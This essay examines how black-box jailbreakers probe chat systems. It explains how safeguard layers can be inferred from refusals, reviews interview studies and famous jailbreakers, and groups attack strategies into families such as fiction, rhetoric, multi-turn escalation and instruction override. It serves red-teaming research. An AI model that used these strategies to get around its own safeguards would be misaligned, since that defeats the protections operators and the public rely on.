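# Intuition and technical knowledge in black-box jailbreaking

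## What an outsider can see of a chat system, and two kinds of knowing

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chat system such as ChatGPT or Claude to give an answer its safeguards should prevent. Some people write jailbreaks for fun or for misuse. Others do it as red-teaming, attacking a system to find and report its weaknesses. Most of them work from outside the system. They can't see the model, its operator's instructions or the filters around it, so they send a prompt, read the reply and try again. Many say they go by intuition, and 28 practitioners have described to interviewers how they work. The first question is how much anyone can learn from a reply, because that affects what this intuition could consist of and whether written knowledge of how language models work could serve the same purpose.

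### Behind the chat window

Several components of a chat product shape each reply, although the user sees a single speaker. The main one is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Its developer trains it further to act as an assistant, which includes declining certain requests. The operator places a system prompt before the user's message. This is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the user normally never sees. It can be very short. *Sysformer* (2025), a study of using system prompts to safeguard a model without changing the model itself, includes a two-sentence prompt for a helpful, respectful and honest assistant that answers as helpfully as possible while being safe.

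Many operators add filters, which are separate programs that check messages. An input filter can block the user's message before the model answers, and an output filter checks the model's draft before the user gets it. *Safe responses matter* (2026) describes an output filter called OutGuard, in which several small classifiers take readings at different depths inside the model. The user gets the generated text only if more than half of them classify it as safe. The model's own training, the system prompt and the filters are the system's safeguard layers. Not every system has all of them. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, found no sign of working safety filters in any open-source model it covered. An outsider using a commercial product does not know which layers it has.

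Security researchers classify testers by how much of a system they can access, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) applies their terms to AI. Testers with black-box access can design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access is unrestricted, so testers can see the weights (the numbers set by training) and train the model further. A jailbreaker with black-box access cannot see the weights, hidden instructions or filters. Professional testers often have only black-box access too, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

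Auditors disagree about how much black-box access is worth. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks it as the weakest form of access to a trained model but still defends it as the minimum for any audit, because anyone can repeat a query and the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) objects that safeguards can hide what the model can do, and that rate limits on queries may leave evaluators with too few results for sound statistics. Both points hold, for different purposes. Safeguards get in the way of an auditor who wants to measure the bare model, but they are what a jailbreaker is studying. Black-box access shows the jailbreaker the safeguards as every user meets them, though not how they work internally.

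### What comes back

Each input sent to the target is a query, and the plainest result of a query is a refusal. Even a refusal is harder to recognise than it sounds. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat requests from people who defend computer networks, sorts the usual wording of refusals into statements of inability, references to policy, ethical disclaimers and warnings about misuse. Its detection program counts any reply containing such a phrase as a refusal. Three of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed well with one another, but the program matched their majority label only 80 per cent of the time and counted more refusals than they did.

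Partial answers cause some of that trouble. A reply may open with an apology and then do all or half of what the user asked. *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure* (2026) labels such replies "partial refusal", meaning refusal-like phrasing combined with compliance. The label depends only on the wording, so it can apply whether or not the content is correct. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) adds that applications refuse in different ways, so a detector trained on generic examples may miss the ways a particular product refuses. It also notes that in some contexts what counts as a refusal is a matter of opinion.

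The attack success rate depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether a reply counts as a success. It also depends on whether the rate is the share of attempts that work or the share of forbidden requests for which at least one attempt works. A method that succeeds on one attempt in ten can, given enough attempts, succeed on every request. A universal jailbreak meets a harder standard because the same method must work on most forbidden requests in a domain.

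Some replies start normally and then break off mid-sentence, and a notice may replace the text. An output filter that checks the text as it appears can cause this, but so can a length limit or a dropped connection.

Replies also depend on chance. At each step a language model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different word early on can change the rest of the reply, so the same prompt may get a refusal and then, five minutes later, an answer, even though nobody has changed anything. An outsider can learn how much the replies vary only by sending the prompt repeatedly. Grey-box access would help, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out, because an evaluator who can read the probabilities can estimate that variation directly.

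### One refusal, four explanations

Suppose a supermarket's website has a chat assistant for recipes. A customer asks which wine goes with fish stew, and the assistant replies, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." Training may have made the model wary of recommending alcohol, or the system prompt may confine it to food. An input filter may have blocked the message because it contained the word "wine", so the model never received it. Or the model may have written a good answer, which an output filter blocked because it named a brand.

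Each of these is the start of a working model, a practitioner's set of expectations about how a system will respond and why. All four fit the reply equally well. In terms of probability, a reply shifts the odds between explanation A and explanation B by the ratio

P(reply | A) / P(reply | B).

Each of the four possible causes would make this refusal almost certain, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is close to one, and the customer learns almost nothing about the cause from the refusal.

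The form of a refusal gives some evidence of which part of the system produced it. *UniSAFE* separates system-level refusals, where the user gets an error message or nothing at all, from model-level refusals, where the model writes that it will not comply. A bare error suggests that the refusal came from outside the model. A polite sentence is much weaker evidence of its source, because an operator can have a filter return one, and a developer can train a model to give a stock one. The *Sysformer* experiments used a single fixed sentence as the refusal.

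The customer could resend the question twenty times. If some of the replies are answers, the input filter probably didn't cause the refusals, since a filter with a fixed rule treats the same message the same way every time. The output filter could still be the cause, because it checks a new draft each time and may pass one and block the next. If all twenty replies are refusals, the customer has learned that answers are rare but can't rule them out. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate of answers could still be as high as 14 per cent. Repetition measures how often one prompt gets a given result in one period, but it doesn't explain why, and each repeat uses up a query.

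Changing one thing at a time helps narrow down the reason for a refusal. The customer might ask how much wine goes into the stew. A filter that reacts to the word "wine" should block this question too, while a system prompt that confines the assistant to food should let it through. If the assistant answers, the word filter becomes less likely and the other three explanations remain possible. A refusal makes the word filter more likely, but also a stricter system prompt that forbids any mention of alcohol, which nobody had considered before.

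Three things limit this method. The first is again chance. If one wording brings 12 refusals in 20 tries and another brings 7, the difference may be accidental, because two wordings with the same underlying rate would differ by at least that much about 15 per cent of the time. The second is that changing a word also changes the meaning, as when "drink" replaces "wine". The third is that every layer receives the altered message at once, so the change cannot be confined to one of them.

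The worst difficulty comes from the arrangement of the layers. An answer reaches the user only if it gets past all of them, so the chance of an answer is a product:

p(answer) = p(input filter passes) × p(model complies) × p(output filter passes),

where each factor assumes success at the stage before, and the system prompt has its effect through the middle one. The outsider can estimate only the product. A value of 10 per cent may come from a model that declines nine times in ten behind filters that pass everything, or from an obliging model whose output filter discards nine drafts in ten. Overlapping layers also hide one another. If a word filter and the system prompt both block the wine question, removing the word changes nothing that the customer can see, and the natural conclusion, that the word did not matter, is false. Only a change to both at once would reveal the effect of either.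 A tester with permission to switch off the filters, an arrangement that *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes for official evaluators, could separate filters from model in a handful of queries.

### Knowing and telling

A tester who works by intuition chooses the next prompt because it seems right, without listing explanations like these. The classic account of such knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the fact that a person can know how to ride a bicycle without being able to say how he keeps his balance. Four years later, *The Tacit Dimension* put the idea in the often-quoted words "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi argued that in a skilled act people rely on many particulars while attending to what those particulars contribute to,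 and that focusing wholly on a particular destroys its meaning. A tester who senses that a reply is "close" may be relying on its length or its opening words without noticing either.

Polanyi's phrase covers very different cases. The sociologist Harry Collins, who had studied how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, sorts them into three kinds in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Relational tacit knowledge stays tacit "for no deep reason", for example because someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balance on a bicycle, and scientists could in principle spell it out. Collective tacit knowledge comes from belonging to a community, and Collins sees no way to make it explicit with current knowledge. In his example, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of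 how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable.

Collins also observes that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person who has them. When a tester says in an interview "I just have a feel for it", the interviewer therefore can't tell from the remark which kind the tester is using, and the kinds differ in how far anyone could replace them. A tester who keeps a method secret because it may win a prize has relational knowledge, which one page of notes would make public. Bodily skill can hardly matter much in typing prompts. A sense of what a request implies, or of how a certain kind of person would phrase it, comes from living among other speakers, and on Collins's view would be the hardest part to write down.

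In jailbreaking, tacit knowledge is skill that a person can use but cannot fully state, or has not stated. Technical knowledge is knowledge that can be written down about how language models, their training and their filters work. The two can overlap in one person, since somebody who has read a great deal about training may draw on it without noticing. Tacit knowledge can also be put into words later. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot a dangerous infection before blood tests did. At first the nurses could not explain how. Researchers took them through particular incidents and drew out a set of cues, some of which were new to the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. The cues later went into a training programme for new nurses.

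Donald Schön, who studied how architects, psychiatrists and other professionals think at work, describes what happens when a skilled person's expectations fail, which Polanyi and Collins leave out. *Reflective Conversation with Materials* (Schön and Bennett, 1996), an interview, discusses "reflection in action", in which a surprise interrupts the routine and the practitioner rethinks the problem while still working on it, and so changes the next move. Schön's example from software is close to the jailbreaker's situation. Engineering students at MIT had two programs. One was a tutor that diagnosed their mistakes. It bored them, and they found ways to make it give them the homework answers. The other, a design tool called Growltiger, let them draw a bridge, load it and watch it bend. It had no teaching purpose, but they learned from it because the bridges bent in ways they did not expect and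 they wanted to know why. They already knew the relevant equations but had not connected them with the bridge until its behavior surprised them.

On this account, technical knowledge and trial and error work together, and they meet when something surprises the practitioner. But surprise requires an expectation, so a newcomer who doesn't know what a refusal normally looks like has nothing to be surprised by. Yanow and Tsoukas (2009), who extend Schön's theory in *What is Reflection-In-Action?*, stress that competent practice has built-in standards of evaluation, which prompt the practitioner to reflect.

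### When a hunch deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein started from opposing views of expert intuition. Klein had studied fireground commanders, who usually thought of a single course of action, imagined carrying it out and, if it seemed workable, acted on it. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure that he understood each one, but the training school's results showed that his assessments had predicted almost nothing. The two agreed that skilled intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something the expert has stored in memory. Such intuition can therefore develop only if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person can learn them through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. It can develop even where chance plays a large part, as in poker, where good players learn which bets are favourable.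 Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is skilled, because lucky hunches feel the same as skilled ones.

A chat system gives feedback in seconds, so a tester can see the outcome of more attempts in a week than a fire commander sees fires in a year. But the feedback is not always unequivocal. The reply shows the outcome without its cause, and sometimes even the outcome is unclear. A fluent answer to a forbidden question may be wrong, and a tester who does not know the subject will count it as a success. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments in which experience teaches false lessons. Their example is a physician who kept correctly predicting which patients would develop typhoid, but was infecting them himself by feeling their tongues without washing his hands. A tester can make a milder version of this mistake. He adds a phrase, gets an answer by luck, credits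 the phrase and puts it into every later prompt, so he never finds out what would have happened without it.

Regularity is even harder to assess. A model's trained tendencies don't change while it is in service, and in that respect it is more stable than a fire. But operators replace models, rewrite system prompts and adjust filters, often without telling users. Knowledge of how language models in general interpret a request may stay useful through several versions, while knowledge of one particular filter may become outdated overnight. Both would feel like the same skill to the person who has them. Kahneman and Klein call expertise "fractionated" when it is real for some tasks and absent for neighbouring ones. They consider this the usual case and note that experts find the boundary hard to see.

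Kahneman and Klein also considered when formal methods beat human judgement. In a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, statistical formulas did better than the professionals in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in only 8. They attribute much of this advantage to formulas applying weak and noisy cues more consistently than people do. But a formula needs a measurable criterion of success, a body of similar cases, and conditions stable enough that it doesn't go out of date. An update to a chat system can therefore set back an automated attacker as well as a human one. It hurts static attacks most, because they are fixed in advance and contain only what worked on an earlier version. An adaptive attack, whether run by a person or a program, changes in response to the target's replies, so it can still learn from the current version.

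## What practitioners say they do: interviews and public accounts

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, users began posting screenshots of replies that broke its rules. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews, held in December 2022 and January 2023, with 28 people who made language models misbehave in this way. It examines what the activity consisted of, why people took it up and how they carried out attacks.

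The researchers first approached the people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaking (purposive sampling). At the end of each interview they asked who else was worth talking to (snowball sampling), and they stopped after 28 interviews, when new ones barely changed their categories. This approach finds skilled people quickly in a small scene, but it was unlikely to reach someone who tried for a week, got only refusals and gave up, because that person had no screenshots to post. The study therefore can't show whether successful jailbreakers work differently from unsuccessful ones.

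The participants' education and work varied widely. Eight had doctorates, two had only a high school education and one had dropped out of a community college. They included a distinguished engineer, a penetration tester (who breaks into computer systems for their owners), a game designer, an artist and someone who kept the inventory at a cannabis farm. So people could join this group without a technical education. Technical knowledge may still have helped them, because an enthusiast can learn a lot about language models without a degree.

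The interviews came to 1,603 minutes of video, or just under an hour each. The interviewers did not reveal the study's aims until the end. After the first interview, they prioritized live demonstrations, in which participants shared their screens and talked through their attacks on a model as they carried them out. They used this "think-aloud" method to bring out tacit knowledge. It relies less on memory than an ordinary interview does and lets the interviewer see failed attempts. But participants who have to keep talking may invent reasons for choices they would otherwise have made without any.

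Inie and colleagues analysed the recordings using grounded theory, which builds a theory from interviews instead of testing an existing one. They attached 265 different tags to more than 2,000 passages and then grouped the tags. One of the interviewees joined them as an annotator because they valued his knowledge of the field, which probably improved the reading of the transcripts but made the study less independent of its participants. They mostly avoided counting opinions, but "most" in their text means more than half of the participants, "many" means 7 to 13 and "some" means 4 to 6. They argue that a way of working counts even if only one person uses it. That is fair for a study that maps methods, but such a study doesn't report attack success rates.

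### Five traits

The participants had no common name for what they did. Six called it prompt engineering, four red-teaming and four prompt injection, and participants used at least 18 other terms, including scrying and spellcasting. The researchers settled on "LLM red teaming" (LLM stands for large language model) and defined it by five traits: it seeks out limits, is non-malicious, is manual, is a team effort, and takes what they call an alchemist mindset.

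One participant explained limit-seeking by saying that prompt engineering in general means getting the model to do what you want, while red-teaming means getting it to do something you want and its creators don't. The team effort was informal. Few participants belonged to an official team, but they built on one another's published prompts and were careful to credit each other. One insisted that most of the examples in his well-known blog post were other people's work.

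Two of the traits, "manual" and "non-malicious", owe much to how the researchers chose their sample. They looked for people who write prompts by hand, so the finding that the work is manual isn't evidence that programs would do it worse. They also recruited people who publish their results, and they acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess a crime to them on video, so "non-malicious" describes this community but may not apply to jailbreakers in general.

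The alchemist mindset matters most for the question of intuition. The researchers use the term for a readiness to mix things together and see what happens, without knowing why any of it works. One participant thought "engineering" suggested too much planning and compared the work to hacking at something with a machete. Another, who had a doctorate, liked to call prompts spells and models demons, and the study takes its title from his way of talking. He said the joke kept him honest because it reminded him that "you're just messing around with things you don't understand".

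Inie and colleagues conclude from words like "intuition", "alchemy" and "magic" that the craft depends on tacit and experiential knowledge, some of which would be lost if it were automated. The words alone don't establish this. Polanyi's example of tacit knowledge is a cyclist who reliably keeps his balance but can't explain how. A practitioner who talks of spells is only admitting that he doesn't know why a prompt worked. His results could come from an unspoken skill, but they could also come from making many attempts and remembering the ones that succeeded, which a program can also do.

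### Pictures of the machine

Every choice of prompt relies on some working model of the system, and the participants' metaphors give a view of theirs. They most often described the system as a fortress with walls, guards and back doors. The next most common metaphor was an object in space, which a tester can push in a direction or back into a corner. Others spoke of steering a vehicle, bending a material, invoking a deity or subjugating a servant.

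One participant described jailbreaking as a landscape, using terms from mathematical optimisation. He spoke of gradient descent, which finds a low point by always stepping downhill, and of getting stuck in local maxima. A local maximum is a hilltop from which every step leads down, even though there is a higher one elsewhere. Someone who thinks of jailbreaking this way has a reason to abandon a prompt that small changes no longer improve and start again from a very different one, while someone who thinks of it as a fortress has more reason to keep looking for a gap in the wall.

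Two participants used cake metaphors. One of them, who had a doctorate, said the developers had put an ethics layer on top of the model, then corrected himself and said they had "baked" it in. A layer suggests something like a filter, which a tester might get around, whereas "baked" suggests the model's own training, which leaves no separate part to bypass. He had little evidence to decide between the two. Inie and colleagues cite research showing that metaphors help people apply knowledge to a new field but can also influence their reasoning without their noticing.

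Some working models were much more explicit than a metaphor. One participant wrote his prompts as if for a diligent person with a high-school education who isn't allowed to ask questions. He then read the output, listed its faults and worked back from each fault to the instruction that might have caused it. He also reasoned that because sloppy questions on the internet tend to get poor answers, a model trained on that text should answer a careful, correctly spelled prompt better. This reasoning is technical knowledge in the full sense, because anyone can write it down and test it.

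Another participant had learned that once a model puts werewolves in a story, no later request removes them, and the only remedy is to go back to a point before they appeared. His rule follows from how language models work, since they continue whatever text is in their context, including their own output. But he could have learned it without any theory, by seeing it happen in enough stories.

### Snap judgements and slow ones

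The participant who wrote for the diligent high-school graduate made the study's clearest claim to intuition. He said he had a fair amount of intuition about what the model could and couldn't do, and that much of the work was being able to "make snap judgments about what techniques will work". Yet he could also state rules, reasons and a procedure for finding faults. He may have used the rules so often that he no longer needed to go through them, or he may have judged by feel and supplied the rules when an interviewer asked. An interview can't show which, and the difference matters because in the first case a beginner could learn most of his skill from his notes.

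Kahneman and Klein's account of expertise as recognition predicts snap judgements. They also say that expertise takes long practice, but ChatGPT had been public for two months at most when the interviews took place. Several participants had worked with older models such as GPT-3, and people can send a great many queries in two months. Still, nobody had yet used one product through many versions.

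Most participants who weren't professionals spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, and occasionally a day if they meant to write an article about it. At one query a minute, a four-hour afternoon comes to 240 queries. Few of them planned much beforehand. One described falling into a "trance state of trial and error" for an hour or two over something he hadn't really meant to try. Inie and colleagues see this as an example of what Schön called reflection-in-action, because the tester designs the attack while carrying it out.

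They also argue that intuition and experience are essential to jailbreaking because it is a "wicked problem". The term comes from planning theory and is unrelated to Kahneman and Klein's wicked environments, where people learn false lessons from experience. A wicked problem has no clear stopping point, no complete list of possible solutions and only one chance at each solution. The description suits an artist or hobbyist who plays with a model until the output is good enough, but it suits a competition less well, because the organisers decide what counts as success. The one-chance condition hardly fits jailbreaking at all, since a jailbreaker who gets a refusal can open a new conversation and try again, whereas planners cannot build a motorway twice to compare routes. If jailbreaking needs intuition, the reason has to be something else, such as the number of possible prompts.

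The study's taxonomy shows how many kinds of approach there were. It contains 12 strategies and 35 techniques, where a technique is a concrete move and a strategy is the more general plan behind it. The strategies fall into five families:

- Language strategies (three) work on the form of the text, for example its style or its use of code.
- Rhetorical strategies (two) borrow from the ways people persuade or question one another.
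- Possible-worlds strategies (two) describe a setting in which other rules apply.
- Fictionalizing strategies (three) use existing genres, stories and roles.
- Stratagems (two) exploit the way the system runs, including the randomness of its replies.

These families require different knowledge. According to Inie and colleagues, attacks that override the operator's instructions require some understanding of code or databases, while redirecting a story requires no coding skill. Stratagems often depend on knowing how models compute, or how one model differs from another. Changing the style of a prompt was the only strategy that every participant described. Some of the participants' knowledge could be written in a manual, but how to choose between a formal and a servile tone probably couldn't. That choice is a good candidate for what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge.

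Some participants learned more than they could from a black-box target by running a model in a programming environment and writing the system prompt themselves. One gave the model a secret answer, told it never to reveal the answer, and then attacked it. Because he knew both the secret and the rule, he could tell at once whether an attack had worked. By varying the rule, he could also see how strongly different instructions influenced the model. He compared knowing the prompt with knowing the model's weights.

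This kind of rehearsal removes one of the main uncertainties in interpreting a refusal, because the tester no longer has to guess the hidden instructions. It is useful only to the extent that the practice system resembles the real one. A commercial product may have a longer system prompt and filters that the rehearsal lacks, so an attack that succeeds in practice may fail in the product without any indication of why.

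### Borrowed prompts and missing records

Much of the creativity that seemed individual came from a small community. One participant estimated that about a dozen people on Twitter were really active. They met in group chats, where someone would post something odd and the others would adopt it or vary it. Others gathered on Reddit, Discord and Slack, including a Slack group for professional red-teamers only.

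The professionals depended on this community too. One company's red team had begun with an academic framework for attacking machine-learning systems, but that framework came from work on systems that output a number, such as the probability that a picture shows a cat. When the output became text, the team started over and did what Twitter users had been doing for six months. This is the best evidence in the interviews that trial and error can get ahead of written theory. It is also evidence that people can pass on what they learn by trial and error, because the team could pick up the amateurs' methods by reading their posts, and whatever it learned that way was not tacit in any deep sense.

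Most participants kept no structured record of their prompts or the replies, and many thought they should. One called his notes "a jumbled mess". One participant did keep a spreadsheet that scored different models, and another described a systematic manual search using a grid, with 10 or 20 attack methods along one side and attributes such as race, gender and age along the other. A tester could try each combination to see where a model was most likely to show bias.

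The lack of records weakens the case for intuition more than anything else in the study. People remember the prompt that worked better than the many that didn't, and they post screenshots only of the one that worked. Without a list of failures, a tester can't tell a technique that works half the time from one that works once in 60 tries. One professional, asked whether any model would eventually misbehave, couldn't recall a time when his team had failed. His recollection may be accurate for the models of early 2023, but anyone who kept no list might recall the same thing even if there had been failures.

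Testers who count results can still misinterpret them. One participant described people who regenerate the reply to a single prompt 100 times, get 12 toxic answers and say that the model is 12 per cent toxic. The figure applies only to that prompt, and another prompt might give 0 or 90 per cent.

### Why a prompt ages faster than a strategy

Participants saw attacks stop working from week to week during the study. One was surprised that a classic kind of prompt injection, in which the user's text overrides the operator's instructions, already seemed to have no effect on Anthropic's model. He thought the technique might have lasted only from early to late 2022. By the time Inie and colleagues published the paper, many of the techniques in it no longer worked on the most popular models, partly because the community shared them so openly that developers could read them too.

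The researchers observe that techniques often go out of date sooner than strategies. This is because a particular prompt is a fixed text, which the developer can block or train the model on copies of, and few ordinary users will notice. A strategy such as fiction covers an unlimited number of texts, most of them harmless, so a developer who wanted to block it completely would have to refuse novelists as well. The same surprised participant predicted that attacks which exploit real ambiguity about what is appropriate would keep working longer than those which simply tell the model to ignore its orders. Other participants, one of whom said the models had an incurable "LinkedIn brain condition", were already complaining that tighter safeguards made the answers bland.

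Later researchers drew up their own lists of attack types, and Inie and colleagues report that nearly all the categories in those lists overlap with their own. The overlap shows that people kept using the same strategies, but not that the strategies kept working equally well, because a category can stay on a list even if its success rate falls from 80 per cent to 2 per cent.

A tester's collection of prompts is the part of their skill that goes out of date fastest, and they may not find out how much they relied on it until the model is updated.

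### Researchers who build collections of attacks

Three years later, the field had standard collections of attack prompts and, with them, a different sort of practitioner. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create such datasets or use existing ones in their research. All 22 had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. To keep participants from giving an idealised picture, the interviewers read their papers and datasets beforehand and asked about particular decisions. The interviewers acknowledge that observing people at work can uncover tacit skill, but they used only interviews because they wanted to learn people's reasons and because much red-teaming happens in private.

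Twenty of the 22 described red-teaming as a search. One said that the space consists of all possible combinations of text, too many for anyone to get through, so the hard part is designing a strategy for exploring it. Words like "magic" don't fit this description, in which the skill has moved from writing a good prompt to writing a good procedure for finding prompts. People who think this way judge a method by its attack success rate, how much of the space it covers, how varied the successful prompts are, and how few queries it needs, since each query to a commercial model costs money.

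The other two described red-teaming as detecting inappropriate content, a familiar task in natural-language processing. One looked for replies that contradicted earlier ones, and the other looked for hate speech that users had coaxed out of a chatbot. Both began with fixed labels for what counts as bad output and measured success by standard scores such as F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are bad with the share of bad items that get flagged.

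Alvarado Garcia and colleagues trace the two views to the participants' disciplines, with search coming from reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding good results) and detection from language processing. Their figures make that doubtful as a general rule. Fourteen participants gave language models or language processing as their expertise, but only two people in the study took the detection view, so at least 12 of those 14 must have thought of red-teaming as search. A participant's current project, or what was popular in the field, would explain the pattern about as well. Every participant was trained in computer science, so the study doesn't show how a psychologist or a novelist would see the problem.

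There is better support for the idea that people's view of the task affects what they study. Nineteen participants worked only on single prompts and the replies to them, and three looked at longer conversations. Those three included both people with the detection view, but only one of the 20 who saw red-teaming as search. A single prompt is convenient to search over because a program can generate thousands and score each one. Conversations branch at every reply, which makes them much harder to search this way. Hobbyists faced no such obstacle, and the participants in *Summon a Demon and Bind It* were already describing gradual escalation over several turns in the winter of 2022–23, about a year before an academic paper named the approach.

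Status also affects how these researchers describe their work. One participant, with a background in machine learning, said he disliked research that consists of rewriting prompts because it "does not contribute much in terms of technology". A clever rewording brought admiration among the hobbyists Inie and colleagues studied but little among these researchers, so they had good reason to describe their work as methodical even where they relied on judgement.

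Two participants who used automation also relied on intuition. One read samples of the output to get "a feeling of how the model is actually behaving", and changed his search algorithm based on that impression without turning it into a written rule. The other looked through replies by hand until he saw patterns, then turned them into instructions for an automated judge, as the nurses' impressions of sick infants had become written rules. Automated search may still depend on a person who adjusts it by feel.

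Participants also used judgement to decide what counted as a success. One threw out 100 copyright prompts from a well-known benchmark because he disagreed with their labels. Another wasn't sure whether to class questions about smoking cannabis as harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. A third pointed out that machines can't reliably judge whether instructions for making a poison gas are accurate, and that this takes a professional. Yet none of the 22 had worked with an expert from outside computer science on red-teaming. A search program with an unreliable judge will get better at producing replies that the judge scores as successes, whether or not they contain anything dangerous.

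### The well-known jailbreakers

The strongest public claims for intuition come from people famous for their jailbreaks. The best known goes by Pliny the Prompter or Pliny the Liberator. On 13 May 2024, Pliny posted a jailbreak for GPT-4o about four hours after OpenAI presented the model. When VentureBeat (2024) asked in an interview soon afterwards how Pliny had become so skilled, Pliny credited "Creativity, pattern-watching, and practice!", along with knowledge of many subjects, strong intuition and an open mind.

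Asked how to approach an unfamiliar model, Pliny talked about trying to understand "how it thinks" and then listed things to find out: whether it will play a role, how it writes a poem, whether it can translate or encode and decode text, and what its system prompt might be. A newcomer could work through this checklist in an hour, mostly with harmless requests, but would still not know how to choose an attack based on the answers. Pliny said nothing more specific about that step than "intuition".

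Pliny also said that, as far as Pliny knew, none of these jailbreaks had ever been fully patched, and that when people reported one had stopped working, a few retries or a couple of changed words would bring it back. The magazine reported that OpenAI had patched the GPT-4o prompt. These statements can both be true if the magazine meant the exact text and Pliny meant the idea behind it, which is again the difference between a technique and a strategy. But Pliny's claim is nearly impossible to refute, because a successful retry may be due to chance and a prompt with enough changed words may no longer be the same jailbreak.

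There are also ordinary reasons to be cautious about Pliny's account. Pliny answered by direct message, nobody observed a jailbreak in progress, and Pliny was earning money from red-teaming at the time. Pliny claimed to have started about nine months earlier, which would be August 2023 at the earliest, but VentureBeat dates Pliny's online community for jailbreakers to May 2023. One of those dates is wrong, and a recollection of how a particular prompt came about could also be wrong.

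The notes to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), a podcast interview of 16 December with Pliny and a collaborator, John V, make the bolder claim that jailbreaking is "99% intuition and bonding with the model". The phrase appears without quotation marks in the programme's list of topics, so the wording is the programme's and may not be Pliny's. Nobody measured the 99 per cent. The same line also mentions tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), syntax tricks and switches between languages, all of which one person can explain to another.

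The two guests have explained a good deal. The Latent Space notes describe a public collection of Pliny's prompt templates and a Discord community of 40,000 members. Anyone can use a published template, whatever intuition went into writing it. The notes also say that jailbreakers knew about attacks spread over several turns "years before" academics discovered them. The interviews from the winter of 2022–23 support that order of events, but the gap they document is closer to one year than to several. Pliny stayed out of Anthropic's public jailbreaking challenge, which carried a $30,000 bounty, over objections to how the company ran it and to its refusal to release the data. There is therefore no score from that challenge to compare with Pliny's account.

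HackAPrompt, which organises jailbreaking competitions, says on its promotional site that Valen Tagliabue began red-teaming in 2023 with a background in psychology and won its first contest. It also says he later took first place in an Anthropic competition as the first person to beat all eight challenges. He is a co-author of *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023), the academic paper on the first HackAPrompt contest.

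Tagliabue's background in psychology doesn't show how he won. He may have won because he understands persuasion, and the rhetorical strategies in the taxonomy make that plausible. But by the time of the Anthropic competition he had also helped write a paper about attacks on language models, so he had had plenty of opportunity to acquire technical knowledge. The site advertises red-teaming as a career, which a winner from outside computing helps it do, and it doesn't feature psychologists who entered and lost.

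Joey Melo, another competition winner, gives more credit to study. He was working for the security firm Packetlabs when the company Pangea launched a jailbreaking contest in March 2025. He told SecurityWeek that he spent a month on the contest, doing research and trying again whenever an attempt failed, until one worked and he could move on to the next level. He won every level, and later completed all 39 challenges in HackAPrompt's second competition.

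He says he turns to technical knowledge after a failure, when his own ideas have run out. The contest also gave him clear feedback on whether he had passed each level, which the hobbyists of 2022 lacked, and he kept at it for a month, while most of them had stopped after an afternoon. The feedback and his persistence may explain his success as much as any talent for the work.

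## Laboratory tests of novices and experienced users

Interviews with successful jailbreakers leave out the people who tried and gave up, so they can't show how much experience helps. A better test gives beginners and experienced people the same task and records every attempt, including the failures. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this with 92 people in *Don't Listen To Me*. The participants tried to jailbreak GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced, so the success rates are out of date, but the participants' approaches may be less outdated.

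### One request and four groups

The researchers recruited participants through social media and word of mouth. Each person rated their knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The researchers classed anyone who answered 5 or lower as a novice and everyone else as an expert, and balanced the sample to get 46 of each. Half the novices and half the experts could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, and the rest had to write them alone, which made four groups of 23. All 92 participants had used ChatGPT before, and 59 of them were between 18 and 25.

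All participants tried to get the most detailed reply they could to the same forbidden request, which was for a believable fake news story. The researchers explained what a jailbreak is but showed no examples, because an example might have steered people towards one approach. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked and stop at any time, and everyone received a $15 gift card. Each attempt had to be a separate conversation, so that earlier exchanges wouldn't influence the model.

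Human annotators gave each reply 0 for a refusal, 1 if it didn't refuse but contained nothing useful, 2 for a vague answer, and 3 for a detailed one. Each participant's results were their best score and the total of all their scores.

Experts were more likely to reach a best score of 2 or 3, and their totals tended to be higher. Some novices got only refusals, while others got detailed answers. Yu and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge affects success, but they compared experts with novices only on charts and never tested the difference statistically. Someone who makes 30 attempts will collect a higher total than an equally skilled person who makes 10, so the experts' totals may have been higher partly because they made more attempts.

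The user study's only significance test compared the best scores of people with and without ChatGPT's assistance and found no significant difference (t = −1.4373, p = 0.1159, threshold 0.1). The t and p values don't match, since a t value of that size with 92 participants gives a two-sided p of about 0.15, but the difference isn't significant either way. The result doesn't rule out a benefit from AI help, because the t value corresponds to a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations between the groups, and with only 46 people in each, the true gap could be zero or as large as 0.7.

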